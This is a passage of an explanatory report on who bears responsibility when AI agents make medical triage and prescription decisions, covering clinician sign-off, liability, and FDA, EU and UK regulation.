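The duty to explain falls most naturally on the hospital, since the man dealt with the hospital and may never have heard of the developer. To meet that duty, the hospital needs its log of the case, including what the nurse saw. Asking the agent why it chose level 4 would be a poor substitute, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

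### Whether a signature can carry the blame

A common view is that the clinician who signs off on an AI agent's decision is responsible for it. This has some advantages, because one named person has a reason to take care, the patient knows whom to complain about, and senior doctors already answer for their trainees' work in the same way.

However, it is fair to blame clinicians for an error only if they had the authority to overrule the agent, the information to see that it was wrong and the time to look. The nurse in the example had the authority but not the information or the time. At 120 approvals an hour, each patient gets 30 seconds. If a proper check takes a minute, the nurse can check at most 60 patients an hour, and the other 60 go through unchecked. If the agent underestimates the urgency of one patient in 100, about five such patients would go through unchecked in an eight-hour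 shift. The hospital determined how many recommendations would go unchecked when it set the pace, although the nurse chooses which ones to check.

The comparison with trainees also fails here, because a senior doctor learns a trainee's weak points and can object to supervising more trainees than is safe.

Misplaced blame is unfair, and it can also make decisions worse. If a hospital counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold for escalating a patient is a risk of about 4.8%. A nurse who expects discipline for every miss and none for false alarms might act as if the ratio were 200 to 1 and escalate anyone with a risk above 0.5%. That would protect the nurse but fill the front of the queue with people who could have waited.

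The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

A hospital that wants clinicians' signatures to show that they checked the AI's decisions can cap the number of approvals per hour, show the source of each finding, and let staff record when they were too busy to check. Managers may not welcome these records, because they would document the hospital's share of responsibility for any error.

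### Who has to pay

In the United States, a patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the clinician fell short of what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. This standard is hard to apply while practice is changing. A nurse who follows a bad recommendation that departs from normal practice risks liability, and once most departments use agents, a nurse who ignores a good one may risk it too. The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and may itself have been negligent in choosing the tool or staffing the department. The patient could also sue the developer over a defective product, but US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

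The European Union has settled that point with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The man would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity made the defect excessively hard to prove, a court could presume it once he had shown that it was likely. The directive therefore closes much of the responsibility gap over compensation.

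Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals still allows patients to sue for compensation, but it weakens professional discipline. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company Doctronic as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. A doctor who renews prescriptions carelessly can face professional discipline as well as a lawsuit. Doctronic risks state discipline only if it breaks the contract, so it could avoid discipline for bad renewals that its AI agent made while following every term.

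Losing the waiver would be a serious penalty for Doctronic, whose service depends on it, so the contract does give the company a reason to take care. Mello does not want critics to dismiss the experiment out of hand. She points out that patients' emailed renewal requests add unpaid work to doctors' already heavy administrative load.

### What patients should know

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" does not tell patients what to do. The man in the waiting room needed a more specific notice, such as "A computer program has suggested how soon you should be seen. It has not examined you. Tell a nurse at once if the pain gets worse or you start to sweat." He also needed to know whether a person would check the suggestion and how to reach one.

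Whether to ask patients for consent, as well as telling them about the agent, depends on the decision. Someone who wants a prescription renewed usually has a few days and another way to get the tablets, so agreeing to let an agent decide is a real choice. A man with chest pressure can't weigh the merits of triage software, and asking him to would take time. In an emergency, it makes more sense to tell patients about the agent and give them an easy way to reach a person.

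The main argument for letting patients ask for a human decision is that they may know something the agent didn't ask about, or may be unlike the people it was tested on. Some also want a person to make decisions about their bodies, even if the agent is more accurate. The main arguments against are that the person may be less accurate and that staff would have less time for other patients. If a department sees 200 patients a day and 10% of them ask for a five-minute assessment by a nurse, the assessments take 100 minutes of nurses' time. If 60% ask, they take ten hours. A hospital could manage 100 minutes but might struggle with ten hours, though so many requests would also suggest that patients did not trust the agent. The right to a human decision is also of little use to patients if they have to wait three hours longer for one.

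Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that relies on a patient's explicit consent to make such a decision must let the patient obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidelines, the rule still applies if human involvement is only token, so a nurse who approves an AI agent's decision without reading it might not be enough to exempt that decision.

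The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states have disclosure rules. Since 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write clinical messages to patients have had to disclose this and explain how to contact a person. The rule does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so a great deal again depends on how careful the review is.

### When US device law applies

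The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress has excluded clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

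According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's January 2026 guidance considers whether software supports the professional's judgement rather than replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can review the basis for its output.

An agent could plausibly meet the last condition if it shows a triage nurse the chest pressure, sweating, diabetes and ESI rule, but not if it offers only a paragraph about the patient's "overall risk profile". An agent that assigns the triage level itself isn't supporting anyone's decision. This exclusion also doesn't cover a chatbot that advises the man at home, because he isn't a health professional.

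Software for urgent decisions does not fit the exclusion well. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because people are more prone to automation bias when they have little time to consider other information. The independent review condition, which the January 2026 guidance retains, is also difficult to apply to emergency triage, because a nurse may not have time to read the basis for a recommendation even when it is on the screen. The FDA regulates device makers but not hospital staffing, so a hospital could buy software designed for careful review and then allow staff only 30 seconds for that review.

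### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit.

The paper sorts what software does by two measures of risk. One axis is how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how badly an incorrect output could hurt someone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get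 devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust insulin |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The grid shows how a service can become riskier without any change to its software. Doctronic's agent in Utah works under supervision when physicians approve each prescription renewal before it is issued. In the pilot's third phase, the same agent would autonomously issue most renewals for the same drugs.

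Lenz compares the two axes to the standard method in device engineering, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, less supervision makes errors more likely to cause harm. That is a reasonable general rule, but supervision doesn't reliably reduce errors, as the physicians who reviewed CORA's answers showed. The first axis shows whether someone has an opportunity to stop an error, but a regulator would still need evidence that they do so.

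The FDA also recognises that advice can direct a patient without sounding like an order. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that an output may become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and end with an instruction, so a developer can't judge the risk from the first reply.

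### Escalation in both directions

The FDA is considering the harm from both undertriage and overtriage, which it calls under-escalation and over-escalation, in software that decides whether patients need more urgent care. Hall Render reports that over-escalation may also make patients anxious and lead them to trust the tool less over time. On this view, a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would perform badly even though it would never miss an emergency.

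The proposed tests would examine how long a system takes to escalate as a patient's story develops, and whether it avoids reassuring the patient too much. Both tests would have been useful in Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations, because the models made little use of what patients said after the opening.

Measuring missed emergencies and false alarms doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other. A regulator that set a limit for each would in effect be choosing one weighting for every hospital that used the device, and departments with different numbers of staff might reasonably want different ones. The regulator could instead require developers to publish results at several thresholds and let each hospital choose.

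### Examining a device like a clinician

Because nobody can test everything a patient might type, the FDA suggests a competency-based evaluation, modelled on how doctors are examined and then observed in practice. Its two stages would both test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the language model inside it.

The first stage, benchmarking, tests the system away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's permitted role, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing consistently across groups of patients. For agents, one element is whether the system detects when a tool has failed and stops to involve a person before taking an irreversible action.

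The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check whether the device works in realistic conditions. The options range from tests on old cases that use real patients' words to a prospective study that follows new patients. Between these are silent tests (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), simulated consultations with actors, and clinicians' review of real cases. The FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study, so simulated consultations like those that tested AMIE could count as confirmation for some devices.

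The choice of whom to compare the device with may matter more than any of this. According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or a median clinician in practice. An agent could pass when compared with the median clinician but fail when compared with the panel. Utah's licensing board and state officials disagreed over much the same choice.

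Lenz thinks the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. She argues that the FDA should first explain how a developer can specify what a device with such varied outputs is supposed to do, since the pass mark depends on that.

### What commenters asked for

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* (RAPS is an association of regulatory professionals) reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

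In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them, with harm from both kinds of escalation taken into account. Predictable rules would benefit patients as well as the Chamber's members, because two companies could otherwise describe the same triage agent differently and face different demands. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around a category instead of reducing the risk.

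The paper also objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It proposes that the FDA instead test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. The results on diagnosis and urgency support this, since models that were good at naming diseases were much less reliable at assigning a triage level.

The Chamber's case on patients is weaker. The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the action, and that information for a future appointment is much safer than advice to change a dose now. That is true, but the second axis already accounts for it. When the consequences are the same, a patient at home is usually a weaker check than a nurse, as Afolabi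 and colleagues' comparison of laypeople with physicians suggests.

### Testing before or after release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favours relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of a device in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring does catch problems that no earlier test could, but only after patients have been exposed to them. This moves some of the risk from the company's investors to the first patients, who should at least know that they are early users.

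Someone also has to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the FDA's focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience that is "not always happening". Lenz notes that the FDA has offered to rely on later evidence before but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

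Updates make responsibility even harder to assign. Many devices run on another company's language model, which that company may change without the device maker's involvement. The FDA is considering a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially describe their models' training, known failures and update plans. The device maker would remain responsible for showing that its product is safe. If a model update caused the agent to rate the man with chest pressure at level 4, the device maker would therefore have to explain to the FDA why its checks didn't catch the error.

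### How soon this could become law

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's digital health centre, as saying that the goal this time is "formal policy guidance".

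The FDA may also need new powers. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes but that those for monitoring may require new authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, written by lawyers, goes further, saying the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

There are few precedents so far for generative AI in medical devices. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, as a language model performing a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ over what counts as a generative AI device, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

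Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. General-purpose chatbots are also currently outside the FDA's remit, and Owens considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The discussion paper doesn't settle which products are devices, so even a good framework could fail to cover the software that most patients consult.

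### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly according to its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including triaging patients in emergency healthcare, classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for dispatching ambulances. A developer can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a listed system performs only a narrow task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate their health, so a triage agent would rarely qualify.

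Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, but a hospital that allowed 30 seconds for a check that takes a minute would find it hard to argue that it had given its nurse the necessary support.

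The hospital must also tell patients that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The man with chest pressure could learn what an agent had recorded about him, that it had recommended level 4, and that a nurse had approved the recommendation. The hospital could take all this from its records without knowing what happened inside the model.

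Medical device law provides a second route into the high-risk category. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. An agent that recommends anticoagulant doses would be high-risk by this route, even though Annex III doesn't mention prescribing. An emergency triage agent may qualify by both routes. The AI Act lets a developer combine much of the testing and paperwork for the two laws.

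The route by which the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk affects patients' rights, because the duty to inform patients and the right to an explanation apply only to the uses listed in Annex III. Both would apply when an agent triages a patient in an emergency department, but a patient whose anticoagulant prescription an agent renews would have to rely on data protection and medical law instead. The Annex III entry on emergency triage probably does not cover sorting routine requests in general practice either.

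None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company whose triage agent falls into both categories would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate AI agents by two decades. The MHRA has run a programme called the AI Airlock since 2024 to test how its rules apply to new AI products, and in 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

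NHS clinical safety standards already divide some of the responsibility between the company that makes a health IT system and the organisation that uses it. Each must assess the hazards and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees that work. In the case of the missed heart attack, the developer's officer should have recorded the problem with late answers as a hazard, and the hospital's officer should have asked whether a nurse making 120 approvals an hour could catch it.

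The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's limits on automated decisions but kept stricter limits for decisions that use health data. Patients subject to a significant automated decision must be able to contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a hospital could not avoid these duties by having a nurse approve an AI agent's triage decision without reviewing it.
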